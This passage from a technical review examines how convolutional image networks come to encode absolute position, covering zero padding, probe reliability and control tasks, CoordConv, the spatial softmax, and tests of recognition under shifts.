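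The training task also mattered. Islam and colleagues trained one VGG network to label every pixel by object class (semantic segmentation) and another to pick out the most eye-catching object. The correlations for these networks were 0.982 and 0.969, compared with 0.742 for the classifier. Position is probably more useful for these tasks than for classification, because both require an answer at each location and objects in photographs tend to occupy typical places.

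To test whether padding was the source, Islam and colleagues removed it from the trained VGG16. The correlation fell to 0.381 for the horizontal gradient and to 0.011 for the stripes. They also added padding to the probe that read raw pixels, which was a single convolution. One ring of zeros raised its correlation on the horizontal gradient from 0.012 to 0.274, and two rings raised it to 0.397, slightly higher than VGG16 without padding.

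The remaining 0.381 is puzzling, because unpadded convolutions leave no border signal in the cells. Resizing may explain some of it. Without padding, deeper feature maps lose wider margins, so they no longer line up with the shallower ones after resizing. The mismatch grows towards the edges, and Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, suggested that a network could extract position from a mismatch of this kind. Removing the padding also complicates the test, because it gives a trained network's later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, which may have degraded the features in other ways.

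The 2020 paper also tested networks trained from scratch without padding. In semantic segmentation, removing padding lowered the score from 23.1% to 12.3%, where the score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. Islam and colleagues took this as further evidence that such tasks depend on position information from padding, but their later paper suggests another cause, which is that an unpadded network ends with a smaller feature map. In a segmentation test on small pictures pasted onto a black background, an unpadded VGG network with a final map of three by three cells scored 9.2%. When interpolation kept the map at seven by seven, the score was 61.9%, close to the zero-padded network's 64.1%, so most of the loss in that test came from the lower resolution.

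Their results for other kinds of padding also suggest that zeros rarely bring large benefits. On street scenes, a strong segmentation network scored 74.0% with zero padding and 73.9% with reflect padding, which fills the border with a mirror image of nearby values. Without padding it scored 69.1%. In texture recognition, where position should be irrelevant, reflect padding did better than zeros in all six comparisons.

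### Control tasks

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than from the features of the language model it is applied to. Suppose a probe is trained to predict whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. The same kind of probe is also trained on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, the model's features cannot encode them, and the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as the difference between its accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may have memorised the answers to the real task too.

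For position, the equivalent would be to assign each column a random number, fixed across images, and train the probe to output it. A high score would mean the features distinguish the columns and the probe has learned which number belongs to each, as a decoder does for a place code. A high score on the gradient but a low score on the random numbers would mean the features already vary with position in an orderly way.

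Islam and colleagues called their gradient a "randomization test" because it has no relation to the content of the image. But the gradient is the property under study, so it is not a control in Hewitt and Liang's sense. The stripes are closer to one, because they also depend only on position but neighbouring stripes repeat the same values, so a probe cannot produce them from a steadily rising signal alone. The correlation was 0.34 lower for stripes than for the horizontal gradient with VGG16, and 0.40 lower with ResNet-152. This suggests the features contain something closer to a smooth gradient than to an arbitrary label for each column. With the segmentation network the difference was only 0.17, because the probe could predict both targets well from its features. Stripes are still a regular pattern, so scrambled columns would be a stricter test.

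Another useful control is an untrained network with the same architecture, which shows how much of the score comes from the design alone. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022) included this comparison in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*. With the central spot as the target, the features of an untrained, zero-padded VGG-19 gave an average correlation of 0.518, which fell to 0.142 after training on ImageNet. In ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.096 before training to 0.329 after. A high score therefore doesn't imply that a network learned to represent position, since random filters with zero padding can be enough to produce one.

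### How stable the scores are

Lin and colleagues also trained five copies of each network and probed each one. The table shows their results for trained classifiers alongside a comparison of padding types by Islam, Kowal and colleagues, who used a five-layer VGG network and reported single values. The target is always the central spot, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation over the five copies. Replicate padding repeats the outermost value.

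| Padding | VGG-5 (Islam) | VGG-19 (Lin) | ResNet-50 (Lin) | EfficientNet (Lin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.591 | 0.142 ± 0.139 | 0.329 ± 0.201 | 0.667 ± 0.111 |
| Circular | 0.455 | 0.102 ± 0.136 | 0.184 ± 0.201 | 0.020 ± 0.123 |
| Reflect | 0.409 | 0.116 ± 0.134 | 0.293 ± 0.181 | 0.062 ± 0.116 |
| Replicate | 0.396 | 0.116 ± 0.132 | 0.347 ± 0.205 | 0.131 ± 0.139 |
| None | 0.429 | 0.001 ± 0.220 | – | – |

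Islam and colleagues concluded from the first column that zero padding encodes the most position information. In VGG-19 and ResNet-50, though, the differences between padding types are smaller than the spread between runs. Repeated probes of the same network varied about as much, so most of the spread comes from training the probe.

In the bottom row, Lin and colleagues' unpadded networks scored zero on average, as theory predicts, but with a standard deviation of 0.220, so a single run can easily produce a respectable score. In the five-layer network, the unpadded version scored 0.429, higher than two of the padded ones, which is hard to reconcile with the same paper's claim that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding". Chance may partly explain this score. The photographs may also contribute, because they came from collections made for research on eye-catching objects. Such objects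 tend to be near the centre, so a probe that gives high values to anything object-like will match a central spot fairly well. This should not help with the horizontal gradient, where the unpadded network scored only 0.204, with an error of 0.243 against a baseline of 0.25.

Lin and colleagues called the probe unreliable, which seems right for fine comparisons. The difference between blocks 4 and 5 of VGG16, 0.610 against 0.657, means little if repeated runs vary by 0.1 or 0.2. But their table weakens the broader claim less than they suggest. Zero padding stands out by several standard deviations in EfficientNet. It also does in the untrained VGG-19, where every other kind of padding averaged about zero.

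The blank-image result is the hardest to attribute to an unstable probe. If a network gives every cell of a white image the same values, an unpadded convolutional probe must give the same output everywhere, however it is trained. A correlation of 0.994 is possible only if the features vary with position in a consistent order. So the central finding of 2020 holds: zero-padded classifiers can carry readable information about the absolute position of cells far from the border. It is much less certain how much of this information a given network carries. Lin and colleagues obtained 0.142 for the central spot with VGG-19, whereas the original study obtained 0.814 with the very similar VGG16. The difference between the two networks hardly seems large enough to explain this.

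### Measuring the effect of padding without a probe

As an alternative, Lin and colleagues compared features computed with artificial padding to features computed with the real surroundings of the image. Take the row of seven ones from the section on theory and suppose that it is a crop from a much longer row of ones. With the real surroundings, three applications of the filter [1, 1, 1] give 27 in each of the seven cells. The table compares this with zero padding:

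```
real surroundings   27  27  27  27  27  27  27
zero padding        13  22  26  27  26  22  13
difference          14   5   1   0   1   5  14
```

The last row maps how much the padding has changed each cell. For real networks, Lin and colleagues took 480 satellite images of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, cropped them to the size each network accepts, and used the pixels outside the crop as the real surroundings. Some layers with a stride of 2 pad only one side, which shifts the features slightly, so they aligned the two versions before averaging the absolute difference in each cell over all the images. They measured the strength of the effect as a signal-to-noise ratio, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the features across the map.

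This measure varied far less between copies of a network, and it rose sharply with training. In VGG-19 with zero padding, training raised the ratio from 0.07 to 1.23. With circular, reflect and replicate padding, the ratio rose from 0.00 to between 1.15 and 1.25. Lin and colleagues also tried padding with random values drawn to resemble the neighbouring ones, and the ratio still reached 1.24. Most of the gain came in the first ten passes through the training data, but the ratio in the last layers kept rising until training ended. In the version published a year later, Lin, Tseng and colleagues (2023) concluded that the pattern is "primarily a learning artifact" and depends less on the kind of padding.

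The figures support this less well for zero padding than for the other kinds. With zero padding, the average difference in VGG-19 rose only from 0.0132 to 0.0176 while the ratio grew eighteenfold, so most of that growth must come from a smaller denominator, meaning the features became less spread out. With the other kinds of padding, the difference rose from almost nothing to about the same level as with zeros, so training clearly increased the effect there.

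The measure also has a weakness as evidence of position, because it takes the absolute difference in each image before averaging. If padding raises a cell's value by 1 in half the images and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the measured difference is 1, although the cell's average value has not changed. A large difference near the border therefore shows that padding changes the features there, but the changes may lack the regularity across images that a code for position would need. An unpadded network also scores zero by definition, even if it gets position information from elsewhere. Lin and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to measure only what padding contributes, but they acknowledge that scores from different architectures are not comparable.

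*Padding Aware Neurons* comes closer to identifying a consistent signal. In it, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) searched three pretrained classifiers for individual filters that detect the border. For each filter, they compared the distributions of its activations in the top row, bottom row, left column, right column and centre, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for fully separate ones.

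An ordinary edge detector would also pass this test, because a row of zeros beside an image looks like an edge. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues therefore compared the border activations again, this time with only the strongest or weakest activations from the centre. They counted a filter as padding-aware if its border activations differed even from these extremes. With a threshold of 0.5 on the statistic, 81 filters in ResNet-50 qualified, along with 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, or about 2% of the filters examined. The threshold is arbitrary, and lowering it to 0.4 raised the count for ResNet-50 to 193.

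About three quarters of these filters respond to only one side of the image, so their output distinguishes left from right, which a symmetric border signal could not do. One filter in ResNet-50 responds along the second row from the top, where its three-by-three window does not touch the padding, so it must receive the signal from an earlier layer. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced the zero padding with reflect padding, the response disappeared.

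They also tested whether the classifier uses these filters. In ResNet-50, they switched only the 81 padding-aware filters to reflect padding, without retraining. This changed the average predicted probability by more than 5% for about 210 of the 1,000 classes. Switching the same number of other filters in the same layers had this effect on only a few classes. However, the top class rarely changed, even among the 5,000 images with the largest changes in output, where it changed in 67.

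All of these studies examined designs from 2014 to 2019. ConvNeXt, from 2022, uses 7×7 filters with zero padding, so its border signal can spread three cells per layer instead of one, and the older scores are a poor guide to how much positional information its features hold.

### From cells to objects

Kayhan and van Gemert's corner test addressed a different target, an object's position. They shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 by 56 pixels, placed them in opposite corners of a black square of 112 by 112 pixels, and surrounded the square with black borders of increasing width, up to 512 pixels. They used separate photographs for training and testing, but both positions appeared in training.

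The convolutional weights were either random and frozen, trained on ImageNet and frozen, or trained from scratch on the task itself. Frozen random weights were enough to recover position when the photograph was fairly close to the edge. ImageNet weights worked at greater distances, and training from scratch worked at the greatest. Training on photographs therefore seems to extend the range over which position is available, even though predicting ImageNet labels doesn't require it. As the border explanation predicts, BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, failed far from the border, while ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have much larger receptive fields, succeeded there.

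Subsampling may have helped the larger networks, though. ResNet-18 halves its resolution five times, so its pooled features are guaranteed to match only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. The two positions are 56 pixels apart in each direction, which is not a multiple of 32, so the network could in principle tell them apart without any signal from the border. The random ResNet-18 has the same subsampling and still failed at larger distances, so subsampling isn't enough by itself, but training might have made it more useful.

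A later design, from *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), avoids the problem by placing pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in the squares of a grid, so that every shift is a multiple of 32. In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained to identify which square held the picture, using only the averages that remain after global pooling. Accuracy was 100% for grids of three by three, five by five and seven by seven, with zero, reflect and replicate padding. Because the networks were trained for this task, the experiment shows what pooled features can hold.

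Global pooling removes the map, so the position must be in the channel averages. Islam and colleagues tested this by shuffling the channels at random between the pooling and the final layer. A fixed new order would do no harm, because the final layer could learn it. With a changing order, the final layer cannot know which channel a value came from. They ran the same test with the category of the pasted picture as the target. These are the results with zero padding:

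| Grid | Position, normal | Position, shuffled | Category, normal | Category, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

Islam and colleagues concluded that position depends on the order of the channels and that category largely does not. But there were always ten categories, while the number of positions grew from 9 to 25 to 49. In the smallest grid, where the numbers are nearly equal, shuffling the channels lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points for position and 9 for category, and position was still classified more accurately. Some of the steep fall in position accuracy in the larger grids may reflect how hard it is to distinguish that many positions without using the order of the channels. A fairer comparison would use as many categories as positions.

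The supplement contains an experiment more relevant to what ordinary networks encode. Islam and colleagues froze two ResNet-18 networks, one trained to classify ImageNet and one trained for segmentation, and learned only a one-by-one convolution before the pooling. Since weighted sums and averages can be taken in either order, this is equivalent to a linear probe on the pooled vector. The probe recovered which square the picture was in from both networks, and it again failed when the channels were shuffled. An object's position can thus remain linearly readable after global pooling in a network that was never trained to output it, at least for a single picture on a black background and for squares that all appeared in training.

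*Position, Padding and Predictions* used similar grids to estimate how many of a network's features encode location and how many encode category. Islam and colleagues formed pairs of images that shared one of the two properties, measured how strongly each feature correlated across the pairs, and converted the totals into shares of the representation. For a segmentation network with zero padding and a black background, the shares were 15.2% for location and 14.9% for category. Without padding, they were 12.7% and 12.8%. Islam and colleagues inferred that networks that encode more about position also encode more about category. However, the two shares never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points across all eight combinations of task, padding and background, even for networks trained only to classify, whose task does not require location. The formula may produce this close agreement, and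 Islam and colleagues caution that the absolute numbers might not be meaningful.

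## Training networks to output coordinates, and testing them at unseen positions

In *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) trained small networks from scratch to convert between pixels and coordinates, then tested them at positions held out of training. Ordinary convolutional networks did badly, though few visual tasks are simpler. The researchers who probed frozen networks did not test their probes at held-out positions.

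### Converting between pixels and coordinates

Liu and colleagues placed a 9 × 9 pixel square on a 64 × 64 pixel canvas. The whole square has to fit on the canvas, so its centre can be in 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, and the dataset contains each of them once. They split these positions into training and test sets in two ways. The random split uses 80% for training and the other 20% for testing, so test positions usually have training positions next to them. The quadrant split uses three quadrants of the canvas for training and the fourth for testing.

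In the painting task, the network received the coordinates of a centre and had to pick out that pixel from 4,096. The convolutional version had six layers, each doubling the resolution. Liu and colleagues tried many sizes and training settings. On the random split, the best network picked the right pixel for 86% of the test positions, after more than an hour of training. On the quadrant split, test accuracy was almost zero, even for a network that got 99.6% of its training positions right.

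A near miss counts as an error in this task, so 86% may understate how close the network came on the random split. But in the held-out quadrant, the network gave most of the probability to the same two pixels, whichever of the quadrant's coordinates it received. Training probably contributes to this, because each example raises the score of the correct pixel and lowers the scores of all the others, and a pixel in the held-out quadrant is never the correct one.

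In the reading task, which is the reverse, the network receives an image with a single white pixel and outputs the pixel's x and y coordinates. Liu and colleagues found one convolutional network that worked on the random split and a different one that partly worked on the quadrant split, but none that worked on both. Networks with added coordinate channels solved both tasks on both splits.

| Task | Network | Random split | Held-out quadrant |
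|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | Convolutional | at most 86% correct | almost 0% correct |
| Painting | With coordinate channels (7,553 weights) | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Reading | Convolutional, then fully connected (85,000 weights) | error under half a pixel | fails |
| Reading | Convolutional, then global pooling (12,000 weights) | poor | error of about 5 pixels |
| Reading | With coordinate channels (900 weights) | solved | solved |

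The network that ended in global pooling had no separate weights for different locations, so it could obtain position only from the borders and from subsampling. An error of five pixels is still far better than always answering the centre of the canvas, which would miss by about 21 pixels on average in that quadrant. But the result was sensitive to details such as the number of normalisation layers. Liu and colleagues suggested that max pooling, normalisation and fully connected layers may all affect performance on these tasks, but did not measure each one's effect separately.

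The quadrant split is also a milder test than it may seem, because the held-out quadrant contains no new coordinate values. If that quadrant is at the bottom right, its x values all occur in training at the top right and its y values all occur at the bottom left, so only the combinations are new. A network that worked out the column and the row separately would have nothing new to learn. The failure of the fully connected version therefore suggests that it learned something closer to a list of places.

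### Why a learned readout fails at a new cell

The column probe in the introduction failed in a similar way, at the one column missing from its training. To follow the failure step by step, take a row of four cells and a detector that gives 1 in the cell where the object is and 0 elsewhere. A linear readout is supposed to output the number of that cell:

x = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄

The weights start at zero, and each training step changes them according to the error:

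new wᵢ = old wᵢ + 0.5 · (correct x − output x) · aᵢ

Suppose the training objects appear only in cells 1 to 3. The first time an object is in cell 3, the output is 0 and the error is 3, so w₃ rises to 1.5. It then rises to 2.25, 2.625 and so on towards 3. In the same way, w₁ approaches 1 and w₂ approaches 2. But a₄ is 0 in every training example, so w₄ stays at 0. The final weights are 1, 2, 3 and 0, and the readout fits the training data perfectly. If an object then appears in cell 4, the detector correctly gives 0, 0, 0, 1, but the readout outputs 0.

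The place code contained the position throughout. Only the learned conversion to a value code failed, because one entry in the table that turns cells into numbers had not been learned. *Numerical Coordinate Regression with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Nibali, He and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem on a larger scale. If all the training objects are in the left half of the image, training never properly adjusts a fully connected layer's weights for the right half.

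Real readouts usually have a constant term, and real detectors also respond in neighbouring cells, but neither prevents the failure. With a constant, training from zero gives a constant of 1.5 and weights of −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0, so the output for cell 4 is 1.5. If instead the detector also responds at half strength in the cells next to the object, objects in cell 3 train w₄ somewhat. The table shows the resulting outputs, along with those for a readout trained on cells 1, 2 and 4.

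| Readout | Object in cell 4, trained on 1, 2, 3 | Object in cell 3, trained on 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0 | 0 |
| Weights and a constant | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Weights only, overlapping responses | 2.33 | 3.77 |

In the middle column, no output exceeds 3, the largest value in the training data. Overlap helps more when the missing cell has trained neighbours on both sides, where the error is 0.77 instead of 1.67. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose fully connected network was accurate between training positions but failed in a region without any.

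### Supplying the coordinates

Liu and colleagues solved both splits by adding two coordinate channels to the convolution's input, a design they called CoordConv. One channel holds column numbers, as in the introduction's toy layer, and the other holds row numbers, both scaled to run from −1 to 1. The filters still have the same weights everywhere, but their output can now depend on where they are applied. If the weights on the extra channels are zero, the layer is an ordinary convolution.

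Take a row of six cells with column numbers c from 1 to 6 and a detector output a that is 1 at the object and 0 elsewhere. Let every cell compute

max(0, c + 6a − 6)

An empty cell gives 0, because c is never larger than 6, and the cell with the object gives c. Adding up the row therefore gives the object's column. The same weights (1, 6 and −6) work at every position, including new ones. For painting, the network can copy the target coordinates x and y to all cells. Each cell can then compute a score such as −(c − x)² − (r − y)², where r is its row number, and this score is highest at the target.

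These networks were small, and in the painting task they reached perfect accuracy after 10 to 20 seconds of training. Their success shows that a convolutional network can use coordinates when it is given them, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary network creates coordinate channels on its own.

Liu and colleagues also added coordinates to networks for more ordinary tasks. Adding them clearly improved the detection of handwritten digits scattered over a canvas, where the network must output the coordinates of boxes. The average overlap between predicted and true boxes rose from 0.151 to 0.187. Image classification hardly changed. Over five runs of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share of images with the correct class among the top five guesses rose by 0.04 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Either absolute position matters little for classification, or the network already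 gets enough information about it from its padding. Average scores were higher with coordinates in most of the nine Atari games tested, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

### Fixing the readout: the spatial softmax

The blank entry in the table can also be filled in by hand, at the end of the network instead of the beginning. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, did this for a robot that learned to control its arm from camera images. Their network has three convolutional layers and no pooling, and the last layer produces 32 feature maps of 109 by 109 cells. A *spatial softmax* turns each map into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

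sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all cells in the map. The network then takes the average position under these weights:

x = Σ sᵢ xᵢ and y = Σ sᵢ yᵢ

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the coordinates of cell i. This is a linear layer whose weights are the cell coordinates themselves, and training never changes them. The combination is also known as a *soft-argmax*, because it approximates the location of the largest value (the argmax) but changes smoothly, so errors in the coordinates can still be used to train the filters.

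In the row of four cells, suppose the detector gives 5 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. The softmax assigns 0.980 to cell 4 and 0.0066 to each of the others, so

x = 0.0066 · (1 + 2 + 3) + 0.980 · 4 = 3.96

This works even if all the training objects were in cells 1 to 3, because training only has to produce a detector, and the detector's weights are the same in every cell. The small error arises because the empty cells keep some weight and pull the result towards the middle of the row. With a detector output of 1 instead of 5, the result would be 2.95. Nibali and colleagues saw an effect of this kind in practice, when a network with such a layer was less accurate for body joints very close to the edge of the image.

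Levine and colleagues compared this layer with learned alternatives. They trained networks on about 1,000 images to predict the 3D positions of three points on an object that the robot was holding.

| Network after the convolutions | Average error |
|---|---|
| Softmax, then fixed cell coordinates | 1.30 cm |
| Softmax, then a learned fully connected layer | 2.59 cm |
| Learned fully connected layer | 4.75 cm |
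| Learned fully connected layer, with max pooling in earlier layers | 3.71 cm |

The top two rows are the most relevant comparison because their networks differ only in whether the layer after the softmax is fixed or learned. Using a fixed layer halved the error. For each number it outputs, a learned layer needs 32 × 109 × 109 = 380,192 weights, one per cell value, and a thousand images is little data for learning that many. However, the experiment does not withhold any region from training, so it measures how much training data each readout needs, not whether it works at unseen positions.

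They came closer to such a test with the complete robot. It hung up a coat hanger in every trial, at both training and new target positions. At new positions, its success rate fell from 96.3% to 91.7% for putting a block into a shape-sorting cube, from 91.1% to 86.7% for hooking a toy hammer under a nail, and from 88.9% to 83.3% for screwing a cap onto a bottle. (The hammer test also included new grasps.) These losses are small, which shows that the robot's actions depend on the position it reads from the image. But the vision layers had first trained on objects at random positions across the robot's range, so the new positions were probably similar to ones used in that training.

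Nibali and colleagues tested the same kind of layer on human pose estimation, where a network locates joints such as wrists and knees in photographs. They measured the percentage of joints placed within half a head length of the true location. When they trained on only 1,024 images without augmentation (altered copies of the training images), a network with a fully connected output scored 22%. The soft-argmax did much better, and so did a network trained to produce a *heatmap*, which has a bright spot at the joint and whose brightest cell is taken as the answer. This test also limits the number of examples and not their positions, although they described it as a test of spatial generalisation. A readout with many weights would do worse with so few examples even if they covered the whole image.

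With plenty of training data, the soft-argmax also had the advantage of returning positions between cells. On a coarse heatmap of seven by seven cells, taking the brightest cell scored 44%, while the soft-argmax scored about 84%, a relative improvement of 90.5%. With 56 by 56 cells, the improvement was only 2%. However, *A Multi-rater Comparative Study of Automatic Target Localization Methods* (2022) used the soft-argmax to find targets for brain surgery in three-dimensional scans and found the brightest cell slightly more reliable than the averaged coordinate.

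This layer can output the correct coordinate even when the feature map does not mark the object, because many maps have the same average. For example, equal weights on cells 1 and 3 give a position of 2, although cell 2 is empty. Networks sometimes learn maps like this. When Nibali and colleagues added a training term that required each heatmap to have a certain spread, one network placed four separate blobs around the joint instead of one on top of it. The joint's position could then be recovered only by averaging the heatmap, but the network still located 85.9% of the joints correctly, compared with 86.9% without the extra term.

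The averaging also assumes that each map contains exactly one instance of its feature, as Levine and colleagues acknowledged. Two instances cause the same problem as the two bars in the introduction. With no instance, all four cells in the example have equal weight and the layer outputs 2.5. Because the layer outputs a position even when the object is absent, information about whether the object is present has to come from another source.

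### Whether trained regressors extrapolate

The experiments so far withheld either a quadrant, where every coordinate value was familiar, or no region at all. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) withheld whole ranges of values in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models of 17 types to output the properties that a computer program or a robot had used to generate each image. One dataset, dSprites, contains simple black-and-white shapes that vary in size, orientation and position, with 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. Another, MPI3D, contains photographs of objects on a robot arm that vary in the object's colour, shape and size, the background, the camera's height and two positions of the arm.

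They divided the images in four ways:

- The *random* split ignores the properties.
- The *composition* split withholds certain combinations of values, but each value occurs in training.
- The *interpolation* split withholds values at intervals. For dSprites these include positions 2, 7, 11, 15, 20, 24 and 29 on each axis.
- The *extrapolation* split withholds the top of each range, including positions 25 to 31 on each axis.

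The score is R², expressed as a percentage. A perfect model scores 100, and a model whose squared error equals the variance of the property scores 0. The dSprites results below come from a version with orientations limited to a quarter turn, because a square looks the same after a 90-degree rotation.

| Images | Network | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
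| dSprites | Fully connected | 98.1 | −8.8 | 76.7 | 43.5 |
| dSprites | Convolutional | 100.0 | 53.3 | 99.7 | 78.4 |
| dSprites | Coordinate channels | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 77.2 |
| dSprites | ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 98.7 | 68.6 |
| MPI3D | Fully connected | 97.0 | 3.5 | −37.5 | −37.5 |
| MPI3D | Convolutional | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| MPI3D | Coordinate channels | 98.6 | 27.7 | 18.5 | 15.3 |
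| MPI3D | ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |

These scores combine all the properties, so they do not measure position alone. The low interpolation scores on MPI3D may be due more to the camera height, where one of only three values was missing from training, than to the position of the arm. The extrapolation scores on dSprites look better than they should, because a test image needs only one property outside the training range, and the horizontal position is outside it in only about a third of the test images. A model that output 24 for every position from 25 to 31, and so did not extrapolate at all, would still score above 90 for horizontal position, so a combined score of 78 is possible even if a model completely fails to extrapolate position.

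Schott and colleagues examined the errors more directly by testing the models on images with a single property outside the training range. The models still got the other properties about right, but did badly on the unfamiliar one. The researchers measured how far each prediction was from the training average, then divided that by the true value's distance from the same average. On dSprites the training positions run from 0 to 24 and average 12, so a prediction of 20 for a true position of 28 gives 8/16, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 would be correct extrapolation. Nearly all the ratios were between 0 and 1, so the models pulled unfamiliar values back towards the familiar range, as the four-cell readout did when it had a constant or overlapping responses.

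On dSprites, the coordinate channels raised the score from 53.3 to 99.1 in the composition split but made no difference in the extrapolation split. The improvement in the composition split agrees with their success on the held-out quadrant, which also tests new combinations of familiar values, although the combinations in dSprites involve orientation as well.

The rule for a row of six cells shows how that can happen. Suppose the training objects appear only in columns 1 to 4. The rule max(0, c + 6a − 6) fits these data, but so does

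max(0, c + 4a − 4)

if the network subtracts 3 from the total. The empty cells in columns 5 and 6 now contribute 1 and 2 to every sum, and the subtraction cancels them. For an object in columns 1 to 4, the output is exactly right. For an object in column 5, that cell contributes 5 instead of 1, so the output is 4. For an object in column 6, the output is also 4. Both rules are perfect on the training data, and nothing in the data favours the one that extrapolates. In the quadrant split, by contrast, every column occurs in training, so the second rule would produce training errors.

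Pretraining on photographs did not reliably solve the problem either. Pretraining a ResNet-50 to classify images from a large version of ImageNet raised its score on the MPI3D extrapolation split from 22.0 to 54.1, but left its dSprites score about the same, at 68.2.

Schott and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network to copy the true properties from input to output, using the same splits. This tests the readout on a perfect value code, with one number per property. It scored at least 99.6% everywhere, including in the extrapolation split. The readout can therefore extrapolate when its input already has the right form, and the full models fail at converting pixels into that form. The experiment covers only codes that equal the true value or its negative. A code that is bent or compressed towards one end of the range might be harder to extrapolate from.

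### Which tests separate an encoded coordinate from a learned one

A held-out position can thus be new in different ways, and different readouts work for different kinds of new position. The table gives the expected results for the x coordinate of a single object, assuming the detector responds in only one cell and learned weights start at zero.

| Withheld positions | Learned weight per cell | Learned weight per column | Fixed cell coordinates | Learned weight on a value code |
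|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | fails | works | works | works |
| One quadrant | fails | works | works | works |
| A vertical strip | fails | fails | works | works |

When responses overlap, the first failure is much milder, so a good score on a random split is weak evidence about the form of the code. A good score on a held-out quadrant rules out a readout that has memorised individual cells, but not one that has memorised columns. To rule out both, the test has to withhold a strip of x values at every y. The strip should lie at the edge of the image and be wider than the detector's response, because otherwise training on neighbouring positions partly covers it.

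Even then, the result depends on the readout. The soft-argmax works on every split because the experimenter supplies the cell coordinates, so its success shows only that the network has a place code that still works at new positions. A linear readout without a separate weight for each cell, such as one that takes the globally pooled features as input, is not given these coordinates. If it is trained without the strip and still gives correct coordinates there, the features must vary regularly with position, which is strong evidence for a value code. If it fails and the soft-argmax works, the network has only a place code for position.

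Liu et al. and Schott et al. each trained the features and the readout on the same data, which withheld some positions, so a failure at those positions could come from either. To learn what an existing network encodes, one would freeze a network already trained on objects at all positions and withhold positions only when training the readout.

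## Moving the object: whether recognition survives a change of position

Another kind of experiment examines only the network's predictions, not its activations. If a network represents what an object is independently of where it is, moving the object should not change the predicted class. But an unchanged prediction does not establish that independence, because the network's features can still encode position, as those of the toy classifier of bars did before pooling.

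### Shifts of a few pixels

In the 2019 version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a network's top-ranked class. They tested several pretrained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel, so that a thin strip of the scene left the picture and another entered. In another, they shrank the whole photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it somewhere on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel. The table shows how often the top class changed.

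| Network | Shifted crop | Shrunken photograph on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.8% | 19% |

These figures are for networks from the PyTorch library. The ResNet-50 from the Keras library changed its answer in 14% and 29% of cases, so two trained versions of the same design can differ more than two different designs do.

The networks were less stable on the black canvas, even though nothing enters or leaves the picture there. Azulay and Weiss explain this by arguing that stability depends on how closely a picture resembles the training data. When they made the embedded photograph almost as large as the canvas, the newer networks changed their answers about 10% of the time instead of about 30%. Similarly, among the shifted crops, pictures whose features closely matched those of training images almost never changed class, while the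 rate for the least similar pictures approached 30%. Training had included small shifts in the form of random crops, but the networks seem to have learned to ignore them only in familiar-looking pictures. ImageNet offers a narrow range of such pictures, and *Corner Cases* (2025) found that the object of interest is centred in most of its images.

Newer networks are more stable but still not invariant. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, cropped a 224-pixel square from each 256-pixel photograph and moved the crop, which imitates a slight turn of the camera. They measured the effect of a random shift and of the worst shift, where a photograph counts as changed if any allowed shift alters the answer. ConvNeXt, shown in its tiny and large versions, is a convolutional design from 2022, and DINOv2 is a transformer trained on a very large image collection. The last row is the network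 from *Alias-Free Convnets*.

| Network | Class changes, random 1-pixel shift | Class changes, worst 1-pixel shift | Class changes, worst 9-pixel shift | Nearest image changes, worst 1-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 3.9% | 10.2% | 24.8% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 37.6% |
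| Alias-free | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% | 10.2% |

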